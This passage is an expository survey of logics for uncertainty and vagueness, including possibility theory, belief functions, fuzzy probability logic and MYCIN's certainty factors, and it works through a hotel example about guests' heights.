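The tables are still useful. Libkin's evaluation takes little computation, and its only error is that it sometimes answers "unknown" when the data determine the answer. Belnap's logic needs only two entries per basic statement, and it still works when sources conflict, as when passports disagree or a language model affirms both a statement and its negation. *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming* (Han, 2020) uses the four values for a similar reason. Answer set programs can make a statement both true and false, or neither, and two-valued logic handles these cases in unintuitive ways.

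Adding informants or computers doesn't make the logic harder to use. If Belnap's computer passes its reports on to other computers, the number of truth values grows to 16 and then to 65,536. But according to Shramko and Wansing's *Supplement to Truth Values*, the same conclusions follow from the same premises at every stage.

One can also keep the truth tables but drop the claim that they are about truth. *A Classicist's Note on Two-, Three-, and Four-Valued Logic*, by Fulda, assigns two values to reality, three to knowledge about reality and four to beliefs about it. Dubois could accept these labels and still object to calculating with them. He raised that objection against Belnap's logic in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values*. Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied in *Generalized truth values*, so the dispute about what the values are continues.

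A database designer can avoid much of the slow search through completions by combining the two methods. Libkin's evaluation is always right when it returns "true" or "false", so the software can run it on every row and search completions only for the rows that come out as "unknown". John's row would be one of them, and the search would put him back on the guest list.

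## Can a logic grade certainty without treating it as truth?

The operator "known" lets a hotel record that it knows John's weight but not his height. But the operator has no degrees, so it can't distinguish a receptionist who vaguely remembers a tall man at the desk from one who has never seen John. The first has more evidence, but neither knows that John is over 1.80 m. Several logics therefore grade the operator by attaching a number to "certainly" or "probably". The statement inside it, "John is over 1.80 m", is still either true or false in each possible world.

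### Fully possible and not at all certain

Possibility theory, which Zadeh proposed in 1978, gives each possible world a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. A degree of 0 excludes the world, a degree of 1 means that it would surprise nobody, and at least one world must have degree 1. Two measures for statements follow from these degrees:

- The possibility of A is the degree of the most possible world in which A is true.
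- The necessity of A, or its degree of certainty, is 1 minus the possibility of "not A".

Suppose the receptionist with the vague memory gives degree 1 to worlds in which John is over 1.80 m and 0.3 to the rest. His colleague, who knows nothing about John, gives every world degree 1. With A for "John is over 1.80 m", the measures are:

| What the receptionist has | Possibility of A | Possibility of not A | Necessity of A | Necessity of not A |
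| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A measurement of 1.83 m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A vague memory of a tall man | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who knows nothing about A thus finds both A and "not A" fully possible and neither at all certain. Dubois and Prade (1994) prove in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning* that no single probability distribution can treat all unknown statements alike in this way. Suppose we know only that John's hotel room is on floor 1, 2 or 3. For each floor, we don't know whether "the room is there" or "the room is not there" is true, which makes six unknown statements. If all six had the same probability, "floor 1" and "not floor 1" would each get 0.5. The probabilities of the three floors would then add up to 1.5, which is impossible. In possibility theory, all six statements have possibility 1 and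 necessity 0. Nilsson's lower and upper probabilities can also treat all six alike, by giving each the range from 0 to 1.

Defenders of a single distribution often reply that an agent has to bet somehow, and that its bets reveal its degrees of belief. Dubois and Prade answer that being unsure how to bet is different from being ignorant, since someone can know a great deal about a fair die and still be unsure how to bet on the next throw. But the hotel still has to decide whether to order a long bed, and a necessity of 0 on both sides doesn't help, so a system that stores possibilities needs a separate rule for choosing actions.

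The measures aren't truth-functional. For the receptionist who knows nothing, A and "not A" both have possibility 1, but "A and not A" has possibility 0 because no world makes it true. Cheeseman criticised possibility theory for always giving "A and B" the smaller of the two possibilities. Dubois and Prade reply that the theory requires only that the possibility of "A and B" not exceed the smaller one. Probability theory sets the same limit.

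### A chain as certain as its weakest link

Possibilistic logic builds a method of proof on these measures. *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency* (Lang, Dubois and Prade, 1991) describes a version in which a knowledge base can contain pairs such as (A, 0.7), meaning that the necessity of A is at least 0.7. A itself is either true or false, unlike in Rational Pavelka Logic, where the number in a similar-looking pair is a lower bound on how true A is.

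The main rule is a graded form of resolution. Its conclusion gets the lower of the two premises' degrees of certainty. Take these premises:

- John is over 1.80 m (0.7).
- John is not over 1.80 m, or he needs a long bed (0.9).

Resolution cancels "over 1.80 m" against its negation and derives "he needs a long bed" with certainty 0.7. This follows from the possible worlds. Worlds where John is not over 1.80 m have a possibility of at most 0.3, by the first premise. Worlds where he is over 1.80 m but doesn't need a long bed have a possibility of at most 0.1, by the second. Every world where he doesn't need a long bed is one of these two kinds, so "he doesn't need a long bed" has a possibility of at most 0.3.

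If 0.7 and 0.9 were probabilities, the guaranteed probability of the conclusion would be only 0.6. The gap widens in longer arguments, because the conclusion of a possibilistic proof stays as certain as its weakest premise.

Possibilistic logic can grade certainty without treating it as truth because, in the words of Lang and colleagues, it is based on "ordering rather than counting". The rule for necessity-valued premises depends only on which of them are more certain than others. Necessity is therefore a bad measure of frequency. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win, and someone enters "this ticket will lose" for each ticket with certainty 0.999. The logic then derives with certainty 0.999 that all the tickets will lose, even though one will win.

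The ranking is useful when the premises conflict. Lang and colleagues give an example about an election, which runs roughly as follows:

- If the hostages go free, Peter will win (0.6).
- If Peter has a scandal, he won't win (0.9).
- The hostages will go free (0.8).
- Peter will have a scandal (0.3).

In two-valued logic, these contradictory statements would entail everything. In possibilistic logic, the two about the hostages give "Peter will win" with certainty 0.6, and the two about the scandal give "Peter won't win" with certainty 0.3. The contradiction is as certain as its least certain premise, so the knowledge base is inconsistent to degree 0.3. Only conclusions with a higher degree are kept, so it follows that Peter will win. If new reports raise the certainty of a scandal to 0.7, it follows instead that he won't win.

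The cut-off is crude, however. While the inconsistency is 0.3, the system also cannot use any statement with certainty 0.3 or less, even one about the weather that has nothing to do with Peter.

Experts may be able to rank their beliefs but not put numbers on them, and they may not be able to compare all of them. Chatalic and Froidevaux (1992), in *Lattice-Based Graded Logic*, therefore replace the numbers with partially ordered symbols, each with its own "certainly" operator. In one of their examples, a man expects traffic jams (grade *a*), which would make him late for the theatre (grade *b*). He also has some hope of finishing work early (grade *d*), in which case he would go to a restaurant first (grade *c*). If we know only that *c* is no higher than *a* and *d* is no higher than *b*, we can still prove in this logic that being late is at least as well supported as going to the restaurant,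 although nobody has compared *a* with *b*. Because the grades are operators, they can also be nested, as in "John is almost certain that Mike is fairly certain that Tom won't come".

### The probability that the evidence proves it

A belief function, an idea from Glenn Shafer's 1976 book on evidence, starts from probabilities for what the evidence establishes. Its weights go to statements instead of single worlds, and a statement's weight is the probability that the evidence establishes exactly that statement and nothing more. The weights add up to 1, and a contradiction gets none. As Dubois and Prade define them:

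- The belief in A is the total weight of the statements that entail A.
- The plausibility of A is 1 minus the belief in "not A".

Belief in A can therefore be read as the probability that the evidence proves A.

Suppose a porter reports that John is over 1.80 m tall, and a doctor reports that if he is, he needs a long bed. The hotel estimates that the porter is reliable with probability 0.7 and the doctor with probability 0.9, independently. A report from an unreliable source provides no evidence, but it may still be true.

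| Who knows | Probability | What the evidence proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.63 | John is over 1.80 m and needs a long bed |
| Only the porter | 0.07 | John is over 1.80 m |
| Only the doctor | 0.27 | If John is over 1.80 m, he needs a long bed |
| Neither | 0.03 | Nothing |

The belief that John needs a long bed is 0.63, because only the first row proves it. No row proves that he doesn't, so the belief that he doesn't is 0 and the plausibility that he does is 1. The remaining 0.37 supports neither conclusion, whereas if 0.63 were an ordinary probability, 0.37 would be the probability that he doesn't need a long bed.

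If the doctor knew whenever the porter did, both would know with probability 0.7, only the doctor with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.1. The statements proved by the evidence would then form a chain, each entailing the next. Dubois and Prade point out that belief is a necessity measure in such cases, so the belief that John needs a long bed would be 0.7, as in possibilistic logic. If at least one of the two always knew, it would be 0.6, which is Nilsson's lower bound. The three t-norms gave the same figures for Karl's bed, but here the choice between them depends on how the two informants are related, which the hotel can investigate.

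Ordinary probability is the special case in which the evidence always singles out one world. Someone who knows a coin is fair puts a weight of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, so their belief in each is 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about the coin puts all the weight on "heads or tails", so their belief in each outcome is 0.

This flexibility has drawbacks. With four worlds, 15 statements can carry weight, and that number roughly squares each time the number of worlds doubles. A low degree of belief can also mean only that the evidence is poor, even if the statement is very likely to be true. In their defence of belief functions and possibility theory, Dubois and Prade described many of the results on foundations and on combining evidence as preliminary.

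### "Probably" as a vague word

In a paper first presented in 1995, Hájek, Godo and Esteva found a way to use fuzzy logic for probabilities without confusing truth and belief. They argue that a probability is a quantity like pressure or temperature, so one can make vague statements about it. "The room is warm" is more or less true depending on the temperature, and "John is probably over 1.80 m" is more or less true depending on the probability that he is over 1.80 m. They set the second statement's degree of truth equal to that probability.

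Their logic has two layers. Statements in the inner layer, such as A, are two-valued. The outer layer contains statements of the form "probably A", whose degree of truth is P(A), and combines them with Łukasiewicz's connectives. Besides the axioms of Rational Pavelka Logic, there are four kinds of axiom, all true to degree 1:

1. "Probably A", whenever A is an axiom of two-valued logic.
2. If probably (if A then B), then if probably A, probably B.
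3. "Probably not A" is equivalent to "not probably A".
4. "Probably (A or B)" is equivalent to "if (if probably A, then probably (A and B)), then probably B".

The fourth formula expresses the addition rule for probabilities. Let P(A) be 0.7, P(B) be 0.6 and P(A and B) be 0.4. Łukasiewicz's "if" gives the inner conditional the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the whole formula the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9. This equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which is the probability of A or B.

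Hájek and colleagues prove that the degrees of the "probably" statements satisfy these axioms exactly when they are probabilities. They also prove a completeness theorem: the least upper bound of the degrees to which "probably A" can be proved is the lowest probability of A that the premises allow. Suppose "probably A" is true to degree at least 0.7 and "probably (if A then B)" to degree at least 0.9. By the second axiom, "if probably A, probably B" is also true to degree at least 0.9. Graded modus ponens then gives "probably B" to degree 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6, which is again Nilsson's lower bound.

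Łukasiewicz's connectives are truth-functional and probability is not, but a logic can use both without conflict because "and" can appear either inside a probability statement or between two such statements.

| B | Probably A and probably B, with the minimum | The same, with Łukasiewicz's "and" | Probably (A and B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same statement as A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Not A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

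In the middle columns, "and" connects two graded statements. The value of the combined statement depends only on their degrees, so it is the same in both rows. In the last column, "and" belongs to the two-valued inner layer. In the outer layer, "probably (A and B)" is a new basic statement, and the degrees of "probably A" and "probably B" don't determine its degree. The axioms only restrict how the three degrees can be related.

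The outer layer can also be used for other measures. If we read the operator as "certainly" and replace the third and fourth axioms, the degrees become necessity measures. Under one new axiom, a contradiction is not at all certain. Under the other, "certainly (A and B)" has the lower of the degrees of "certainly A" and "certainly B". The resolution rule of possibilistic logic then becomes a theorem, though Hájek and colleagues concede that possibilistic logic doesn't need such an elaborate system.

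Conditional probabilities are harder to express because Łukasiewicz's connectives can't multiply two degrees. "B has a probability of at least 0.9 given A" means that P(A and B) is at least 0.9 × P(A). Hájek and colleagues added the product as another connective, which is enough as long as P(A) is above 0. They found no obvious way to express strict bounds, such as "the probability of A is below 0.9".

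Researchers still use and extend this logic. *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026) applies it to abduction, the search for explanations of an observation. It adds names for particular degrees of truth and an operator that gives a completely true statement the value 1 and every other statement the value 0. One can then express the strict bound by applying the operator to the statement that "probably A" is at least as true as 0.9, and negating the result. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (2025) deals with how hard it is to compute with related logics.

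The word "probably" is partly a technical term here. When the chance of rain is 30%, most people would call "it will probably rain" false rather than 0.3 true. Another membership function for "probable" might match ordinary speech better, but the degrees would no longer obey the addition rule.

### Will the next visitor be tall?

So far the statement inside the operator has been sharp, but "The next visitor will be tall" is vague, because the visitor's height may turn out to be borderline, and uncertain, because the hotel doesn't know that height.

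In 1968 Zadeh defined the probability of such a "fuzzy event" as the average degree of membership, weighted by probability. Suppose the hotel expects one of four heights and uses its earlier membership function for "tall", which rises from 0 at 1.65 m to 1 at 1.85 m.

| Height | Probability | Degree of "tall" | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.65 m | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 m | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
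| 1.75 m | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.85 m | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The probability that the next visitor will be tall is the sum of the last column, 0.4.

If a travel agent telephones the hotel to say that the visitor is tall, Dubois and Prade use the same numbers to update the probabilities. They multiply each height's probability by its degree of "tall", then divide by the sum of these products. The new probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the hotel had no initial probabilities, Dubois and Prade would use the degrees of "tall" as degrees of possibility. A height of 1.75 m would then be possible to degree 0.5, but this would not mean that the statement "the visitor is 1.75 m" is half true.

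Averages of this kind are not truth-functional, even if the degrees of truth are. At each height, the hotel can calculate the degree of "tall and not tall" as the minimum of the degrees of "tall" and "not tall". The average of these minimums is 0.2, but the minimum of the two separate averages, 0.4 and 0.6, is 0.4. Halpern's *Intransitivity and Vagueness* also treats a degree of truth as an average over worlds. It finds that the degree of "not A" is then 1 minus the degree of A, but that no formula gives the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B.

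A single average also doesn't show whether a visitor's height is borderline or uncertain. A visitor who is certain to be 1.73 m tall gets 0.4 as well, and so does one who is either 1.60 m, with probability 0.6, or 1.90 m, with probability 0.4. The hotel has nothing more to find out about the first visitor's height, but a telephone call would settle whether the second visitor is tall.

### Is belief an average of degrees of truth?

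*Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe, 2016) examines a more ambitious use of such averages, Nicholas Smith's thesis that "degree of belief is expected truth-value", where "expected" means averaged over the possibilities an agent considers. Smith defends degrees of truth for vague words, and this one rule covers every case. The truth value of "John is over 1.80 m" is always 0 or 1, so the average is an ordinary probability. If John is known to be 1.75 m, "John is tall" has only one truth value to consider, 0.5, so the degree of belief is also 0.5. The degree of belief that the next visitor is tall is 0.4.

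The thesis fits the version of the betting argument in which a ticket pays a statement's degree of truth, because the fair price of such a ticket is the statement's average truth value. Under both, beliefs about vague statements need not obey the laws of probability, and someone may have to half believe "John is tall and not tall".

Keefe argues that the account fails, and that we shouldn't expect a theory of vagueness to provide a detailed, uniform account of belief. The relation between what a vague sentence means and what a speaker thinks need not be simple or always the same, even when the speaker knows all the relevant facts.

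The hotel example raises a related difficulty. Someone who knows that the visitor is 1.73 m tall and someone who is unsure between 1.60 m and 1.90 m would have the same degree of belief in "the visitor will be tall", but only the second has a reason to telephone. A defender of the thesis can correctly answer that the two people have different beliefs about the visitor's height, but then the hotel has to store those beliefs as well as the average.

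The averages don't show that truth comes in degrees, either. If "tall" has a sharp minimum height, and we give equal weight to every possible minimum between 1.65 m and 1.85 m, the claim that the next visitor is tall also gets 0.4, but the claim that the visitor is "tall and not tall" gets 0.

### Clearly tall, borderline or clearly not

Lawry keeps borderline cases separate from uncertainty by combining probability with three truth values. In each possible situation, a statement is clearly true, borderline or clearly false, and Kleene's truth tables determine the values of compound statements. The middle value stands for a borderline case, not for missing information. An agent may be unsure about the facts, where the borderline region begins and ends, or both, and represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the possible situations.

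Each statement then has two degrees of belief. The lower one is the probability that the statement is clearly true, and the upper one is the probability that it is not clearly false. *A Model of Multi-Agent Consensus for Vague and Uncertain Beliefs* (2016) uses such pairs to let several agents reach agreement, and it measures the vagueness and uncertainty of the pairs. For a single statement, vagueness is the upper degree minus the lower one. Uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities of the three truth values, which is 0 when one value is certain.

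Suppose the hotel counts visitors of 1.85 m or more as clearly tall, those of 1.65 m or less as clearly not tall, and everyone in between as borderline. This separates the three visitors who all had an average of 0.4:

| What the hotel knows about the visitor | Average degree of "tall" | Lower belief | Upper belief | Vagueness | Uncertainty (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four heights in the earlier table | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.37 |
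| Exactly 1.73 m | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.60 m or 1.90 m | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.97 |

The pair does lose the difference between visitors of 1.70 m and 1.80 m, since both are borderline. The hotel can recover some of that difference if it is unsure where the borderline region ends.

Lawry calls the midpoint between lower and upper belief a "truth degree", somewhat reluctantly, because it measures belief. The name marks a link with fuzzy logic. Suppose the agent knows all the facts about Karl and is unsure only how strictly to use the words "tall" and "heavy". The possible situations then form a sequence from the vaguest use of the words to the sharpest, and each sharper use keeps all the clear verdicts of the vaguer ones. For example:

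| Use of the words | Probability | Karl is tall | Karl is heavy | Karl is tall and heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaguest | 0.6 | Borderline | Borderline | Borderline |
| Middle | 0.2 | True | Borderline | Borderline |
| Sharpest | 0.2 | True | True | True |

If borderline counts as one half, the midpoint is 0.7 for "tall", 0.6 for "heavy", and 0.6 for "tall and heavy", which is the lower of the two. Lawry proves that the midpoints in every such sequence follow Zadeh's formulas for "and", "or" and "not", and that any assignment of degrees that follows those formulas comes from exactly one such sequence. The police officer whose witness calls a suspect short to degree 0.6 can therefore take this to mean that the suspect is clearly short with probability 0.2 and borderline with probability 0.8.

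It also shows that the minimum gives the right value for "and" only in special cases. Suppose the next visitor is equally likely to be clearly tall and clearly not heavy, or clearly heavy and clearly not tall. Then "tall" and "heavy" each have a midpoint of 0.5, but "tall and heavy" has a midpoint of 0, not the minimum of 0.5. Lawry concludes that degrees with a probabilistic meaning are truth-functional only under strong assumptions, which will rarely hold outside restricted settings.

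The midpoints can also be interpreted as betting prices. Suppose two people bet on whether the next person through a door is tall, and agree to toss a fair coin if the person is borderline. The fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar is then the midpoint. If the ticket paid only for a clearly tall person, the fair price would be the lower belief.

Kleene's tables make "tall and not tall" borderline whenever "tall" is, so this contradiction can have a midpoint as high as 0.5. Lawry accepts that this is controversial and also works out a version with supervaluations, in which contradictions are always clearly false. The lower degrees of belief in that version are Shafer belief functions, and they are necessity measures when the situations again form a sequence from vague to sharp. The minimum and maximum rules then hold only for some sentences, such as those that join unnegated statements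 with "and" and "or", and even then only under an extra condition on the sharpenings.

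## How have graded methods performed in expert systems, controllers and ontologies?

People who built working systems had to choose numbers before logicians had agreed on what the numbers meant. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN, an expert system, which is a program that applies rules obtained from specialists. MYCIN gave advice on blood infections and meningitis. According to the team's account, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the specialists used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so the programmers needed rules that could be less than certain.

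### MYCIN's arithmetic

One MYCIN rule, printed in *Details of the Consultation System*, applies to an organism whose identity is not yet certain. If the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1. Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that it measures how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion, not how strong that belief should be afterwards. A rare disease can therefore remain improbable despite a high positive factor.

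MYCIN calculated with these factors as follows:

- Conditions joined by "and" get the lowest of their factors, and conditions joined by "or" get the highest.
- The program multiplies the result by the rule's own factor. If the least certain of the three conditions above has a factor of 0.7, the conclusion gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the total is x + y(1 − x). Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76.

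MYCIN also ignored a rule if the combined certainty factor of its conditions was 0.2 or lower, to avoid asking doctors questions that could hardly matter.

The team found several faults in this scheme. In the first version, the program subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, and a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just below the threshold. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which in this example gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or more than 0.99. The result still depended on how the rules were written. A rule "if A or B or C, then D" with a factor of 0.5 gives D 0.5 when all three conditions are certain, but the same knowledge written as three separate rules gives 0.875. Many weak rules also add up quickly, so that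 ten rules with factors of 0.2 give 0.89.

The factors also varied in meaning. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* partly because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence had a small effect, or that the rule's writer was only 20% sure it had any. A doctor asked whether an earlier dose had been "adequate" could answer "Yes (0.7)", which looks more like a degree of truth. The team knew of fuzzy logic but thought it would add unnecessary detail here.

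MYCIN gives a conclusion a certainty factor of 0 when the evidence for and against it is equal, and also when there is no evidence. Piero Bonissone's 13 requirements for handling uncertainty, which *Responses* reprints, include a clear distinction between conflict and ignorance, and MYCIN's single number doesn't make that distinction.

### Good advice from rough numbers

MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study* outlines a test in which MYCIN and eight people from Stanford recommended treatments for ten cases, and eight impartial judges marked the answers. MYCIN earned 65% of the available points. The five faculty members earned roughly 40% to 60% each, and a student earned 30%. (The course page lists these percentages as if they were points out of 80.)

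William Clancey and Greg Cooper then tested how much the exact factors mattered. They rounded the factors in the rules to coarser and coarser scales and reran ten cases. When the only positive values were one third, two thirds and 1, five of the ten cases still produced the same list of suspected organisms and the same treatment. When the only positive values were 0.5 and 1, nine of the ten lists changed, but seven of the treatments stayed the same.

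Chandrasekaran concludes that MYCIN owed its success to its medical knowledge and would have done as well with any of several other ways of calculating certainty. Its rules could usually reach a correct conclusion in more than one way, so correct conclusions scored far higher than incorrect ones. Paul Cohen similarly argues in *Responses* that the best AI work on uncertainty treats the choice of calculus as a detail.

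The experiment supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. MYCIN looked for drugs that would cover all the most likely organisms, so a change in the list of organisms often didn't change the prescription. The team conceded that if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was the best.

### What the formula assumes

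MYCIN's developers avoided probability theory partly because the medical programs of the time assumed that symptoms were independent once the disease was known, which was often false. Heckerman showed in 1986 that MYCIN's certainty factors require a stronger independence assumption.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a positive certainty factor equals 1 minus the reciprocal of this ratio. A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.4 to a ratio of about 1.67. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios can be multiplied under Bayes' theorem, giving about 4.17. This converts back to a certainty factor of 0.76, the same value that MYCIN's formula gives.

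The formula is therefore correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The older programs needed only independence given each disease. With more than two possible hypotheses, the extra requirement is almost impossible to meet. In Heckerman's example of an unidentified aircraft, speed and fuselage size may be independent for any one type of aircraft. But "not a fighter" covers everything from light aircraft to airliners, and the larger aircraft in that group tend to be faster.

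A related problem, which Heckerman and Eric Horvitz first pointed out in 1987, is that uncertain rules don't work in isolation. In two-valued logic, anyone who knows A and "if A then B" can infer B, however they learned A and whatever else they know. MYCIN treated uncertain rules in the same way. Heckerman shows what can go wrong with a story about Sherlock Holmes, whose neighbours telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing:

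- Watson's call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a factor of 0.5, and Mrs Gibbons's call supports it with 0.9. Together they give 0.95.
- The alarm supports "there is a burglary" with a factor of 0.99, so the calls support a burglary with 0.94.
- Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and hears on the radio that there has been one. The report supports an earthquake with a factor of 0.9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm with 0.95.

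Under MYCIN's rules, the radio report alone would now support a burglary with a certainty factor of 0.94. It should instead make a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains why the alarm is ringing. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't help, since that rule would also apply when nobody had called and the report had no bearing on burglary. The only complete fix within the scheme is to write a separate rule for every combination of observations.

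Shared sources cause a different error. After the Chernobyl disaster, radio, television and newspapers might all report thousands of deaths. If each report has a factor of 0.6, the three together give 0.94, even if all three journalists copied the same telephone interview.

Bayesian networks avoid both errors because the designer draws arrows from each cause to its effects, including from the interview to all three reports. They also let doctors estimate how often a disease produces a symptom, which doctors find easier than estimating how strongly the symptom suggests the disease. MYCIN needed the second kind of estimate because its rules had to run from symptom to disease. Shortliffe himself came to favour Bayesian networks, and *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, concludes that they overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

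The choice of calculus mattered in at least one system, Pathfinder, which diagnoses diseases from lymph-node tissue. Heckerman compared several methods in it, and an expert rated the diagnoses from Bayes' theorem, assuming evidence was independent given each disease, above those from a method that makes the same assumptions as MYCIN's formula. Pathfinder had to rank dozens of diseases that look alike under a microscope, so small errors in the numbers could change its answer.

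### Elkan's search for fuzzy expert systems

MYCIN scored an "and" statement by taking the minimum of its parts' values, as fuzzy logic does, but its numbers were about evidence. For his 1994 article, Elkan searched the abstracts in databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no report of a deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty.

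He also checked recent conferences. At a 1993 conference on innovative applications of AI, three of the 16 papers on deployed systems described systems that used fuzzy logic in some way. CAPE estimated parts, Dodger evaluated data from non-destructive tests, and DYCE diagnosed problems in manufacturing yield. All three gave their input data degrees of membership in fuzzy sets but used other methods to draw conclusions. None used fuzzy "and", "or" and "not" to reason about uncertainty. At a 1992 conference on fuzzy systems, every system in use was a controller.

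A search like this can miss a lot. Companies often don't publish descriptions of their software, and an abstract may not mention the method of inference. But the critics had a chance to name the systems that Elkan had missed, and he looked up what they cited:

| System | Purpose | What Elkan found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CADIAG-2 | Medical diagnosis | Impressive, but still in clinical trials |
| RUM | Tool for building expert systems | The only published application was a prototype |
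| MILORD | Tool for building expert systems | Later versions used a finite number of truth values |
| OPAL | Scheduling jobs in a workshop | "Under development" in the paper cited |
| TAIGER | Expert system using possibility theory | No claim that anyone had deployed it |
| FRIL | Programming language | A language, not an application |

Zadeh also mentioned a system for trading securities, but Elkan found evidence only that it had been tested. Two other critics wrote that the Nikkei share index had "reportedly gone consistently higher using fuzzy logic", citing only their own unpublished course notes. Elkan found this claim hard to understand, let alone believe. His reply was incomplete because he couldn't obtain two papers that Zadeh cited, on acupuncture and road maintenance. But his critics hadn't shown that any of the systems in the table was in routine use.

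To make graded reasoning fast in RUM, Bonissone and colleagues had to allow only rules without variables at run time, prohibit circular chains, and treat a statement and its negation as if they were unrelated. Certainty values then pass through the rules in time proportional to the size of the rule base. If the lower bounds for a statement and its negation add up to more than 1, a separate procedure has to find the source of the conflict, which can take exponential time.

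CADIAG-2 influenced later work for the longest time. Its rules give figures for how often a symptom occurs with a disease and how strongly it confirms the disease, and its program combines these figures with fuzzy operations. Pavel Klinov and colleagues later read the rules as conditional probabilities and found that no probability distribution could satisfy them all. The group behind CADIAG-2, led by Klaus-Peter Adlassnig, went on to build a system that monitors infections in intensive care at Vienna General Hospital. It uses fuzzy sets for borderline findings, such as a temperature just below the usual limit for fever. In 1994, Elkan could not find a deployed medical system that used fuzzy sets. This system is one, but its fuzzy sets soften the thresholds on measurements, as they did in Dodger and DYCE.

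### Why did fuzzy control succeed?

Fuzzy controllers, by contrast, were already on sale in 1994. Matsushita used one to stabilise the picture in its camcorders, and Honda put one in the automatic transmission of the 1994 Accord, though its brochures called it "grade logic". Elkan accepted that such controllers worked well, and cited one that overshot its target less and settled faster. He denied that the logic was the reason, and credited these features instead:

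- Most controllers have fewer than 100 rules, and many have fewer than 20.
- The rules lead directly from sensor readings to settings. No rule uses another rule's conclusion.
- The rules record visible correlations, not a theory of how the machine works.
- The rules contain numbers that engineers can tune.

These features make a controller easy to improve. If a heater overshoots, an engineer can change one rule slightly, check the result and repeat. But in a system with long chains of rules, a bad result could come from almost any of them. Tuning also hides a poor choice of formula for "and", because the engineer adjusts the numbers to suit the formula. Elkan concluded that other numerical rules would work just as well if tuned with the same care, and noted that researchers had already used one such method to control a simulated spacecraft.

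Berenji, who worked on fuzzy control at NASA, replied that Elkan had reversed cause and effect. He argued that fuzzy controllers need few rules because each fuzzy word covers a wide range of readings, and neighbouring rules blend where their ranges overlap. He also disputed that such controllers are always shallow. A helicopter controller by Michio Sugeno's group had several layers, each feeding its results to the next, and a NASA controller for docking the Space Shuttle learned from experience. Berenji thought the docking task would have been very hard, if not impossible, with other symbolic methods, but he didn't report a comparison.

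Mamdani, who pioneered fuzzy control in the 1970s, gave a more specific explanation. The standard industrial controller, known as PID, calculates its output from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Changing any one of its settings affects its behaviour under all conditions. In a fuzzy controller, an engineer can change the rule for a cold room without affecting how the controller behaves in a warm one, and the transition stays smooth because the meanings of "cold" and "warm" overlap.

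Berenji and Mamdani are probably right that fuzzy sets were useful, since a controller with few rules needs some way to fill the gaps between them. But they describe interpolation, as in Takagi and Sugeno's method, which doesn't require any particular logic of "and" and "or", and Elkan never denied that it helps. Several of fuzzy logic's defenders said much the same. Klir and Yuan wrote that most simple fuzzy controllers on the market weren't explicitly based on fuzzy logic, and Zadeh gave the logic itself, as opposed to fuzzy sets in general, only "a very minor role" in such controllers. Mamdani thought the controllers' success could no more prove fuzzy logic correct than the success of computer circuits could prove that George Boole had found the laws of thought.

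Interpolation is also limited by the number of rules it needs, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input is described by five words, ranging for example from "very cold" to "very hot", a complete set has 25 rules for two inputs and 15,625 for six. Elkan expected larger fuzzy controllers to meet the same difficulties as other large AI systems. The layered designs that Berenji mentions are one response to this, and Elkan pointed out that they borrow their organisation from mainstream AI.

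### Ontologies with degrees

An ontology is a knowledge base that defines the concepts of a field and how they relate. Many ontologies use a description logic, a restricted form of first-order logic in which a program can always decide whether the definitions are consistent. A hotel's ontology might state that every tall guest needs a long bed. In a fuzzy description logic, John can be a tall guest to degree 0.5 and a bed long to degree 0.8.

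"Some" and "every" then need graded versions. To calculate how true "John has booked some large room" is, the program combines, for each room, the degree to which John has booked it with the degree to which it is large, and keeps the highest result. If he has booked two rooms that are large to degrees 0.4 and 0.7, the statement is true to degree 0.7.

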